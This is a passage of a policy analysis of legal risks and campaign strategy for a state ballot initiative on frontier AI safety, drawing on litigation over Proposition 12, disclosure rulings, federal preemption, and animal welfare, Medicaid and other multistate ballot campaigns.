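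All nine justices rejected the farm groups' broadest argument, that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Many ordinary state laws have that effect. In earlier cases, the Court had mainly been concerned with states that favored their own businesses, and Proposition 12 treated California farmers the same as all others.

The justices disagreed about a narrower claim based on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that decision, courts can strike down even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

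| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs against these benefits? | Did the farm groups allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court weigh them |

Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burden against its benefits, and five thought the burden was substantial, but only four thought both. Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought the burden was substantial but that judges could not weigh farmers' financial costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty without second-guessing the voters.

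A frontier AI measure could use the same design by applying to any developer that offers a model in California. It would not favor local companies, since many of the companies it regulated would be Californian. But Barrett's reasoning would help it less, because its purpose would be to prevent accidents and attacks. A company could argue that judges often compare the cost of a safety rule with the harm it prevents, and that the measure's benefit is speculative. Sponsors should put evidence of the risk into the measure's findings and be ready to prove it at trial.

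A rule that depends on sales in California does not clearly reach a model that a Texas company trains in Texas and uses only internally, even if that model is dangerous. A law that tried to reach it would regulate conduct with no obvious connection to California, and even the justices who upheld Proposition 12 saw constitutional limits on such laws.

Litigation over California's animal welfare rules continued after the state won in the Supreme Court. In July 2025 the US Justice Department sued California over its rules for eggs, including those in Proposition 12. The department argued that the Egg Products Inspection Act overrides these rules, because the 1970 federal law bars states from adding their own requirements on the quality and condition of eggs. No deadline prevented the suit, which came more than six years after the vote. A federal administration that dislikes a measure can look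 for an old statute that conflicts with it.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment probably threatens an AI safety law more than the Commerce Clause does. It limits laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them, and most existing frontier AI laws rely on disclosure requirements.

Two 2024 rulings on California internet laws show the danger that courts could block disclosure and risk-assessment rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. The law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online services assess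 the risk of exposing children to harmful content and plan how to reduce it.

The same court has since ruled more favorably on laws that require companies to disclose facts. In November 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

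The court is also considering the first challenge to an AI transparency law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their generative AI systems' training data. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and a district judge refused to block the law. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeals judges seemed skeptical of xAI at a hearing on November 18 and cited recent decisions on drug prices and climate. They had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Supporters of AB 2013 who filed a brief in the case warned in Tech Policy Press that a win for xAI would show others how to attack every state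 AI transparency law, including SB 53.

A published safety plan falls between these precedents. The tests a company ran, their results and its security incidents are facts, much like emissions. The company's estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe is closer to the reports on financial risk that the court blocked. A measure would be easier to defend if it mainly required facts and used a severability clause to separate them from any required forecasts.

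Requiring companies to publish their plans also raises a property claim. An analysis on Mondaq argues that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets could amount to taking its property without compensation, and that the claim is stronger when a law covers systems that predate it. A sponsor could apply the requirement only to new models and let companies give sensitive details to the regulator in confidence. This would make the law safer from legal challenge, but the public would learn less.

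Mandatory tests look less exposed to legal challenge because they regulate what a company does before release. The risk rises if the test measures whether a model's answers are harmful to read, which resembles the assessment in *NetChoice*. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks is easier to present as a safety inspection.

A licensing rule would be more vulnerable. If a model's output counts as speech, a law that requires the government's permission before release could look like a prior restraint, the kind of restriction courts are most reluctant to allow. Courts have not settled whether output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's words were protected speech.

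Minnesota's experience suggests courts will take such claims seriously. In 2026 the state banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously and only one House member voted against it, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. xAI sued days before the law took effect. The district judge refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A frontier AI measure is unlikely to be as popular as that ban.

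### Section 230 and liability

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability for information provided by others, and overrides state laws that conflict with it. Social media companies use it as their main defense when users post something harmful. An AI developer would have trouble using it, because its own system writes the output. During arguments in a 2023 case about Google, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the protection might not cover AI-generated text. The two members of Congress who wrote the law have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

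Even a broad reading of Section 230 would not help a company much against duties to test or publish, because those duties don't treat the company as the publisher of anyone's words. A liability rule for AI companies therefore looks safer under Section 230 than one for social networks, especially if it covers harm from a model's actions, such as a cyberattack. It is more open to challenge where a platform only hosts AI-generated material that its users post.

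### Massachusetts: a technology law delayed for years

Under the rule of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can override state law explicitly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal law or obstructs its purpose. Carmakers used the obstruction argument against a Massachusetts initiative that 74 percent of voters approved in November 2020.

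The initiative concerned telematics, the systems that send data wirelessly from a car to its manufacturer. According to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025), cars with telematics had to have a standardized open platform from model year 2022, giving owners and independent repair shops direct access to mechanical data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, sued that same month, arguing that opening the systems would force carmakers to weaken protections against hacking and would therefore obstruct federal vehicle safety law.

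The case then moved slowly. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the case was pending. One judge held a trial in June 2021 but never ruled. Subaru and Kia avoided the requirement by switching off telematics in new cars sold in the state. The state announced it would start enforcing the law in June 2023, and that month federal safety regulators told carmakers that federal law overrode it. The regulators softened their position in August.

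A second judge dismissed the suit on February 11, 2025, more than four years after it began. The judge held that the trade group lacked standing (the legal right to bring the case) and had not shown that the law obstructed federal law, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025).

The carmakers appealed. At the hearing on February 3, 2026, one appeals judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law, Mondaq reported, and the panel urged both sides to negotiate. The attorney general refused, partly because her office could not change the statute. The court had not ruled by late August, according to National Law Review's *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*. The same trade group is also fighting a similar initiative that Maine voters approved in 2023. Maine's legislature has since kept most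 of that law but delayed the deadline for the shared data platform until September 2027.

No court struck down the Massachusetts law, but the carmakers' lawsuit delayed its enforcement for years. A similar delay would do more damage to an AI measure, because its definitions could be obsolete before anyone enforced them. A sponsor can't prevent a lawsuit, but can write duties simple enough to enforce immediately, such as publishing test results, which requires no new technical platform.

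### Federal preemption of state AI law

A popular vote does not protect a state law from federal preemption. In 1994, 59 percent of California voters approved Proposition 187, which would have denied most public services to undocumented immigrants. A federal judge blocked most of it because immigration is a federal matter. Courts would also block an AI initiative, even one that amended the state constitution, if it conflicted with a valid federal law.

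As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law overriding state AI rules, and the federal pressure has come from the executive branch. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order listed interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations as possible grounds. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

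EPIC, the privacy group that opposed OpenAI's ballot measure, argues that neither a president nor the commission can override state law in this way. That seems right about the executive order, which instructs federal officials. The government still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a law Congress passed.

The Justice Department has nevertheless changed one state's law without a court ruling. It joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems. The department objected to the act's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Colorado then agreed to temporarily stop enforcing the act against xAI, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement.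 The department also backed xAI in the Minnesota case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

California's legislature could not rewrite an initiative under this pressure, as Colorado's did with its own law, unless the initiative's amendment clause allowed the change. This limit would protect the law from frightened legislators, but it would also make it harder to fix a real legal flaw in time to end a suit.

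In October 2026 the department merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters. Its stated focus is criminal misuse of AI, but it also coordinates the department's civil suits, so the challenges to state laws could continue.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The main proposal since then is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold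 as SB 53. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable laws and protections for minors in place.

Democrats won both houses in November, so the bill's prospects in the new year will depend largely on them. Trahan has published an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may proceed without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could veto her version. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. A compromise he would sign might restore the stricter preemption.

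The table applies both versions and the constitutional objections above to the four main parts of a frontier AI measure. The last two columns are estimates, because Trahan has not released the full text of her version and courts could read "transparency" or "audit" broadly.

| Part of the measure | Main constitutional objection | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests | Weak, unless the tests judge content | At risk if outside auditors are required | Survives if stronger than the federal rule |
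| Published safety plans | Compelled speech, trade secrets | Barred | Survives if stronger than the federal rule |
| Liability for harm | A model's output may be speech | Survives under general law; special AI duties uncertain | Probably survives |
| License before release | Prior restraint | Not directly barred, but at risk if it depends on audits | Probably survives |

Requirements to publish plans are the part most open to challenge on both grounds, although they are the mildest form of regulation and the one legislatures have been most willing to pass.

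At a debate on December 1, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticized a proposed three-year ban on state AI rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress enacted such a ban in mid-2027, it would block the affected parts of a November 2028 initiative until mid-2030.

Politicians who defend state authority often make an exception for catastrophic risk. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington handles dangers that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Washington is therefore less likely to override a ballot measure on children's chatbots than one on frontier AI safety. Federal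 law is likely to displace measures aimed at catastrophic risk sooner, though their donors may consider that a success if the federal law is strong.

### Who defends the measure

A state's attorney general normally defends its laws, including those that voters passed, but this defense can fail when officials dislike the measure. Gray Davis, who had opposed Proposition 187, became governor of California in 1999 and settled the litigation over it that year, ending the state's appeal.

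When state officials decline to appeal a ruling against a voter-approved law, its sponsors cannot simply take over the case in federal court. In 2008 California voters approved Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. A federal judge struck it down in 2010, and the sponsors appealed after the governor and attorney general declined to. California's supreme court confirmed that state law let the sponsors speak for the state. But in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that they had no standing to appeal, which left the trial judge's ruling in place. The Court reasoned that the sponsors had no personal stake beyond wanting the law enforced, and that they were not the state's agents because they held no office and answered to no one.

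The decision mainly affects appeals. Sponsors can still ask to join a case at trial and present evidence, and they can defend a measure in California's own courts. But if a federal court strikes down the measure and the state does not appeal, the law stays struck down.

Since the Supreme Court accepts that a state may choose who represents it, a sponsor can write the choice into the initiative:

- **Independent counsel.** Some California initiatives require the attorney general to appoint an outside lawyer if state officials refuse to defend the law, and set aside money to pay for it.
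- **Another agency.** Proposition 24 lets other state agencies step in. In a 2022 case from North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that a state may authorize more than one set of officials to defend its laws. An AI measure that creates a regulator could give it this power and its own lawyers, though a governor who appoints the regulator's board could weaken its resolve.
- **People with a stake.** If the measure gives families or whistleblowers a right to sue, those who have already used it might have standing to appeal. Someone who only might use it later probably would not.

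It is unclear whether federal courts would accept an independent counsel who answers to no official, so the agency option looks safer. Either way, the sponsor should set aside money for its own lawyers after the election. The Massachusetts suit has lasted longer than a governor's term, and a state that begins by defending an AI measure may have a new attorney general, who could stop defending it, by the time the case reaches an appeal.

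## The record of animal welfare measures

Farm animal advocates offer the closest precedent for an AI safety campaign. Since 2002, this small movement, partly funded by effective altruist donors, has used initiatives to regulate a large industry with powerful allies in state legislatures. Its main statewide measures restricted gestation crates, in which a pregnant pig cannot turn around; veal crates, which confine calves in the same way; and battery cages, small wire cages that each hold several hens.

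All five measures in the table passed. Most of the figures come from Ballotpedia, including its *California Proposition 12, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)*. The Florida spending figure comes from Keller (2014), *A pig in a poke*, and the figure for Proposition 2's opponents comes from Lovvorn and Perry (2009), *California Proposition 2*.

| Measure | What it did | Yes vote | Supporters spent | Opponents spent | Cost of signatures |
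|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Amendment 10 (2002) | Banned gestation crates | 54.8% | About $4 million | n/a | n/a |
| Arizona Proposition 204 (2006) | Banned gestation and veal crates | 62% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| California Proposition 2 (2008) | Required room for pregnant pigs, calves and hens to turn around and stretch | 63.4% | n/a | Nearly $9 million | $0.4 million |
| Massachusetts Question 3 (2016) | Banned tight confinement and the sale of products from it | 78% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
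| California Proposition 12 (2018) | Set minimum floor space, including for products from other states | 62.7% | $13.3 million | $0.4 million | $2.2 million |

The advocates chose the states and the wording carefully, so these results don't show how an average animal welfare measure would do. Lovvorn and Perry, Humane Society lawyers who worked on Proposition 2, count 28 animal protection initiatives that passed between 1990 and 2008, on subjects from cockfighting to bear baiting, but they don't count the ones that lost.

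### What volunteers saved

The Proposition 2 campaign submitted 790,486 signatures, about 1.8 times the requirement, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 2, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2008)*. It paid a petition firm $416,756, or 96 cents per required signature, and volunteers gathered the rest. A children's hospital bond, also an initiated statute on that ballot, needed the same number of signatures and cost $2.37 per required signature. At that price, the Humane Society's money would have bought about 40 percent of the required signatures, so volunteers probably gathered more than half.

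Ten years later the requirement was 16 percent lower, but Proposition 12's signatures cost five times as much. The campaign paid $6.01 per required signature, almost exactly the average for California that year, which suggests that volunteers saved it little. A campaign flyer published by Pet Life Radio gave the total as more than 660,000 signatures, a surplus similar to the earlier campaign's.

An AI safety group would struggle to repeat the 2008 signature drive. The Humane Society could call on thousands of volunteers who already cared about animals, and the campaign received 25,000 individual donations. The campaign needed only 433,971 valid signatures, while a statute for the 2028 ballot will need about 665,600.

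### Modest demands and early polling

According to Keller, advocates began in Florida because polls showed that voters there disliked gestation crates and because the state's pig industry was too small to resist much. In about 1999 they asked Steve Basford, a pig farmer, to help them get a law through the legislature, but he declined. The amendment affected only his farm and one other, so the coalition spent about $2 million per farm, most of it raised outside Florida. It clearly cared more about setting a precedent than about those two farms.

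Proposition 2's requirements were also modest. Farmers had to let hens, calves and pregnant pigs lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around, and had six years to comply. Lovvorn and Perry argue that an animal measure does well if it is simple and moderate and its sponsors have polled it properly. Their account is partisan, but the polls support it. Proposition 2 led by 63 to 24 percent in July 2008 and by 60 to 27 in late October, and it won with 63.4 percent. Most California initiatives lose support during the campaign, but Proposition 2 kept its support despite a nearly $9 million industry campaign against it.

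Proposition 2 also passed despite a less favorable title. Its sponsors had called it the Prevention of Farm Animal Cruelty Act, but the attorney general changed the title to "Standards for Confining Farm Animals." Opponents said the original title had inflated the July poll and that only 16 percent of respondents had been aware of the issue, according to The Poultry Site's *Voters Do Not Understand Proposition 2* (2008). The result still matched the poll, so support may not have depended on the word "cruelty."

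The campaign's timing was lucky. In January 2008 the Humane Society released undercover video of workers at a slaughterhouse in Chino, California, using forklifts and electric shocks on cows too sick to stand. The plant supplied beef for school lunches, and the video led to a huge recall. In October another group released footage from one of the state's largest egg farms.

During the Proposition 2 campaign, the Humane Society's lawyers accused egg producers of fixing prices just as the industry was warning that the measure would make eggs more expensive. They also sued over a plan by the American Egg Board, a marketing body that the US Department of Agriculture supervises, to set aside $3 million to help defeat the measure. A federal judge blocked the plan before the election.

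### Pressure on companies and a deal in Ohio

The measures affected farms far beyond the states that passed them. Shortly after the Arizona vote in 2006, Smithfield Foods, the world's largest pork producer, said it would phase out gestation crates. In 2007 the American Veal Association called on all US producers to move calves into group housing by the end of 2017, and it says they did. In 2012 McDonald's asked its pork suppliers to stop using gestation crates, and other large buyers followed. By contrast, the Florida and Arizona measures directly affected only about a thousand animals by some counts, according to Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement.

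It is hard to say how much of this the votes caused, because advocates were also pressing the same companies directly and customers were already asking for better treatment of animals. But Smithfield's announcement came within months of the Arizona vote, and companies had reason to expect more measures in other states.

In 2009, Ohio farm groups tried to preempt a Humane Society ballot measure by backing a constitutional amendment to create a state board that would set standards for livestock care. The legislature put the amendment on the ballot, and voters approved it. The Humane Society started a petition for its own measure anyway, but dropped it in 2010 after farm groups agreed to phase out gestation and veal crates and accept a halt to permits for new battery cage farms.

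In a 2014 study quoted by Rethink Priorities, Smithson and colleagues projected that 63 percent of Ohio voters would have supported a measure like Proposition 2. They concluded that the egg and pork industries made concessions to avoid a public defeat. They also suspected, but could not prove, that Ohio's egg producers then wanted other states to adopt the same rules so that competitors would face the same costs.

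California egg producers had fought Proposition 2, which applied only to farms in the state. Once they had to follow it, they joined the advocates in lobbying for AB 1437, a law that applied the same standard to eggs from elsewhere. AI developers might also try to extend a rule they had opposed, although a law that covered every model offered in California would leave them less to ask for.

The farm lobby didn't always make a deal. Missouri legislators put a "right to farm" amendment to the state constitution on the 2014 ballot, and it passed very narrowly. It protects modern livestock methods, so advocates there would probably have to repeal it before they could win a measure like California's.

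### Open Philanthropy's $4 million

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, recommended $4 million for Proposition 12. That was the campaign's largest contribution and 30 percent of what it raised. The money came through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy gave few public reasons for the grant. Its grant page describes what the measure would require and places the grant within its work on farm animal welfare, but doesn't estimate the number of animals affected or the chance of winning. Lewis Bollard, who investigated the grant, had discussed the strategy in a 2017 conversation. An EA Forum post cites that conversation to argue for using initiatives against groups such as farm lobbies.

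The timing of the gift made it safer. The California Secretary of State (2018) lists $3 million of it as given on October 2, about five weeks before the election. The measure had already qualified, and no farm trade association had formed a committee against it. An AI safety donor could also wait until late in the campaign, but only if someone else had paid for the signatures. The same list names Cari Tuna, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, next to the nonprofit with a gift on the same day, so giving through a 501(c)(4) did not keep her name out of the public record.

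Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the legal defense. It supported the Humane Society's work on the case in 2022 and gave $37,123 to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, to coordinate supporting briefs in the Supreme Court. After the Court upheld the measure in 2023, *A Big Supreme Court Win for Farm Animals* (Bollard 2023) called it the nation's strongest farm animal welfare law.

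Proposition 12's only organized opponents were other animal advocates. The Humane Farming Association raised $689,279 to fight it, and PETA opposed it too. They objected that the measure would let farmers keep hens in cages until 2022 and then adopt the egg industry's guidelines for cage-free housing. An AI safety measure could face similar criticism from people who want a complete halt to frontier development.

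### Measures that asked for more

Voters have been much less willing to shut farms and slaughterhouses than to improve conditions in them. In November 2024, about 64 percent of Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, although the city had only one. The same day, about 85 percent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a measure to phase out large animal farms. Sonoma produces a lot of eggs and had voted for Proposition 2 in 2008.

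Oregon's Initiative Petition 28 would have removed the exceptions for hunting, fishing and livestock farming from the state's animal abuse laws, but it never reached the ballot. Its sponsors submitted 142,784 signatures in July 2026 and needed 117,173 valid ones, or 82 percent of the total. Willamette Week's *Hunting and Fishing Ban Fails to Make November Ballot* (2026) reported that only about 73 percent were valid. At that rate, the campaign would have needed about 17,700 more signatures to qualify.

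The campaign for an Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals had little money to buy signatures. It raised just over $300,000 (Shumway, *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals won't be on the ballot*, 2026). That was still enough to collect far more signatures than in its earlier attempts, when it gathered about 2,000 for the 2022 ballot and 40,000 for 2024 (Jefferson Public Radio, *Even the backers of measure to ban hunting, livestock in Oregon think*, 2026). About three quarters of its circulators were paid this time. Its donors included PETA and a consultant living in St. Petersburg, Russia, who gave $35,000 (Jefferson Public Radio, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won't make it onto the November ballot*, 2026).

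The sponsors of Oregon's petition to ban hunting and fishing never expected to win. David Michelson, one of the chief petitioners, hoped to build support and gradually shift public opinion, according to KLCC's *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot* (2026). In the short term, the petition embarrassed likely allies. Every Democrat in the Oregon House signed a letter against it, and Republicans still tried to link the party to it during the election. Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, said she was "relieved" when it failed. A ballot measure to ban frontier AI development might put sympathetic politicians in the same position and make them less willing to support a milder bill afterwards.

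### What the laws changed

The measures gave farmers years to comply, and some of the rules took effect even later than planned.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | Florida's ban on gestation crates takes effect |
| January 2015 | Proposition 2 takes effect, and AB 1437 extends its standard to eggs from other states |
| January 2020 | Proposition 12 requires 43 square feet per veal calf and 1 square foot per hen |
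| January 2022 | Proposition 12 requires 24 square feet per breeding pig and cage-free housing for hens |

Lovvorn and Perry estimated that Proposition 2 would protect more than 20 million animals, most of them hens, but the measure did not free the hens from cages. It described what a hen must be able to do but set no minimum space, and regulators decided that larger cages, with about 0.8 square feet per hen, were enough. Egg producers sued, arguing that the wording was too vague, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2015, reasoning that anyone can measure a hen's wingspan. The wording was still too loose to do what its sponsors wanted, so they returned to voters in 2018 with exact space requirements, in a campaign that cost $13.3 million.

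Proposition 2 also assigned no state agency to enforce it, leaving the work to local police and sheriffs. Proposition 12 fixed this by making two state departments responsible. State analysts estimated that enforcement could cost up to $10 million a year, according to the California Secretary of State. Grocers had a defense if they had relied in good faith on a supplier's written certificate. An AI measure could copy this rule to protect small companies that build products on a larger developer's model.

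The two departments were supposed to write Proposition 12's regulations by September 2019. They had not finished by January 2022, when a judge delayed enforcement of the pork rules against grocers until six months after the regulations became final. Pig farmers and suppliers still had to comply on time.

Evidence on egg prices is weaker than either side's claims. In 2018 the California Farm Bureau, which opposed Proposition 12, said that egg prices had risen 33 percent since Proposition 2 passed and that the state's egg production had fallen significantly. Inflation was about 17 percent over those ten years, and bird flu killed tens of millions of hens in other states in 2015, so the law probably caused only part of the increase. The cost to each voter was small. The average American eats roughly 280 eggs a year, so even an extra 50 cents a dozen would cost a person about $12 a year.

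Florida taxpayers also compensated Basford, who sold his breeding pigs for slaughter because he could not afford new barns, which would have left him less efficient than farmers in other states. Courts later held that the amendment had in effect taken his equipment, and in 2014 the legislature paid him $1.15 million, including interest and legal fees.

The amendment did greater harm to other campaigns. Critics mocked Florida for protecting pregnant pigs in its constitution, and in 2006 legislators used this example to persuade voters to require 60 percent approval for future amendments. That rule passed with 57.8 percent of the vote. In 2024, amendments on marijuana and abortion failed because of it, with about 56 and 57 percent, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2024).

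Opponents have also asked Congress to override the state laws. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would have stopped states from setting standards for farm products from other states, but the final law left this out. Members introduced a similar bill, the EATS Act, in 2023, but that Congress did not pass it.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The most useful lesson for the sponsor of an AI initiative is probably to ask for something modest. Voters approved a rule that hens should be able to stretch their wings but rejected measures that would have closed farms. Requiring companies to test their most powerful models and publish the results is closer to the hen rule, while banning the training of larger models is closer to the farm closures.

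Starting in a state with a weak industry would work less well for AI safety laws. Florida's amendment applied only to pigs kept in Florida, so pork companies elsewhere had little reason to pay for a campaign against it. AI companies sell the same models in every state, so an Idaho safety law covering any model offered there would affect the same developers as a California law and give them the same reason to fight it. A law limited to models trained in Idaho would have little effect, so it would attract little opposition.

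An AI safety measure would also face opponents with far more money. The nearly $9 million that opponents spent in 2008 is worth about $14 million today, while very wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to fight California's billionaire tax in 2026. Farmers are numerous and each has a limited stake, so they depend on trade associations to raise money, and in 2018 those associations didn't form a committee. Proposition 12's supporters outspent its opponents by about thirty to one. Its victory is therefore weak evidence of whether a measure can win when a few very rich companies are determined to stop it.

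Voters could also judge the animal measures from a photograph of a caged hen, because the hens were already suffering and most people thought cruelty to animals was wrong. The case for frontier AI rules rests mainly on harm that hasn't happened and on technical claims that experts dispute. Opponents could exploit that uncertainty more easily than the egg industry could defend cages. A measure on children's chatbots would be closer to the animal measures, because parents can read the conversations and families have described what happened to their children. That may help explain why legislators passed SB 1119 almost unanimously after SB 1047 faced much more opposition.

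Rules on animal housing are also easier to write than rules on AI safety, and they go out of date more slowly. An inspector can measure floor space, yet the Humane Society still needed two initiatives and ten years to get wording that required cage-free housing. An AI measure that called for "adequate" safety tests would leave regulators even more room to accept weak ones. Barns changed little between 2008 and 2018, so advocates could try again with a second initiative. AI developers would release many new generations of models in ten years.

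## Medicaid, minimum wage, cannabis and election reform campaigns across states

Farm animal advocates won all five of their main measures, so their record can't show why donor-funded measures fail. Four larger programs, on Medicaid, minimum wage, cannabis and election reform, are more useful for that. In each, national donors paid for similar measures in one state after another, and the programs have lost often enough to test the usual explanations for success.

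| Program | Main national funders | Record | 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid expansion | The Fairness Project | 7 of 8 measures passed, 2017–2022 | South Dakota voters kept their expansion |
| Minimum wage increases | Unions and progressive groups | 28 of 32 passed, 1996–2025 | Oklahoma voters rejected an increase |
| Recreational cannabis | Rich individuals, later cannabis companies | 14 of 26 initiatives passed, 2010–2024 | Massachusetts voters kept legal sales |
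| Open primaries and ranked-choice voting | Unite America and allied donors | Alaska adopted both in 2020; seven states rejected one or both in 2024 | Massachusetts voters rejected open primaries; Alaska voters kept their system |

The wage count comes from Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma State Question 832, $15 Minimum Wage Initiative (June 2026)*.

### Medicaid expansion

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states federal money to extend it to adults earning up to 138 percent of the poverty line, but the Supreme Court left each state free to refuse. In late 2017, eighteen states had still not expanded Medicaid, according to Axios' *Why there won't be a wave of Medicaid ballot initiatives*.

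The health care workers' union behind California's billionaire tax founded the Fairness Project, a Washington group, in 2015. Giving Compass reports that the group's Medicaid expansion campaigns started in Maine, where Governor Paul LePage had vetoed expansion five times. The Fairness Project then became the main funder of similar campaigns elsewhere, spending close to $5 million in five states in about a year. AI safety donors turned to initiatives for much the same reason, after Governor Newsom's vetoes in California.

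It looked for states that allowed initiatives and whose legislatures had refused to expand Medicaid. That ruled out some of the largest states, since Texas has no initiative process and Florida requires 60 percent of the vote. Local enthusiasm alone was not enough. In Missouri, a volunteer who needed 100,000 signatures suspended his drive in February 2018 after failing to win over the state Democratic Party, PBS NewsHour reported. Missouri voters approved expansion two years later, after a campaign with national backing.

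The core of the text stayed the same from state to state, but the first campaigns proposed statutes, while the later ones in Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota proposed constitutional amendments.

| State | Vote | Yes vote | Form | Full expansion began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | November 2017 | 59% | Statute | January 2019 |
| Idaho | November 2018 | 61% | Statute | January 2020 |
| Utah | November 2018 | 53% | Statute | January 2020 |
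| Nebraska | November 2018 | 53% | Statute | October 2020 |
| Montana | November 2018 | 47% | Statute | Voters rejected the measure |
| Oklahoma | June 2020 | 50.5% | Amendment | July 2021 |
| Missouri | August 2020 | 53% | Amendment | October 2021 |
| South Dakota | November 2022 | 56% | Amendment | July 2023 |

These states are mostly conservative, so the measures needed Republican votes. In Nebraska, Republican women favored expansion by 13 points in the Fairness Project's polling, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The Commonwealth Fund credits the wins largely to the federal government's promise to pay at least 90 percent of the cost. Few other initiatives can offer voters a benefit funded mostly from outside the state.

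Montana's measure would have continued the state's existing Medicaid expansion and raised tobacco taxes to fund it (Culleton, 2018). Tobacco companies spent about $17 million against it, and it failed. The tax increase alone probably doesn't explain the defeat, because Utah's measure raised the sales tax and passed on the same day. A sales tax costs everyone a little, so no single industry had a strong reason to fund a campaign against it. Montana's legislature renewed the expansion the next year.

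Voters who approved Medicaid expansion waited between eight months and nearly two years for the full program. In Maine, Governor Paul LePage delayed it until his successor, Janet Mills, took office. Utah's legislature replaced the initiative with a narrower version that covered about 60,000 fewer people and cost the state more, since Utah had to pay 32 percent of the expense instead of 10. The full expansion took effect only after federal officials declined to pay the higher federal share for the narrower version.

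In 2026, South Dakota legislators proposed an amendment that would have ended the voter-approved requirement to cover adults under the Medicaid expansion if the federal share of the cost fell below 90 percent. About 56 percent of voters rejected it, according to early returns in Black Book Market Research's *Midterm 2026 Healthcare Ballot Results and Impacts Across 13 States* (2026). Donors who help pass a measure may have to spend more later to defend it.

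### Minimum wage

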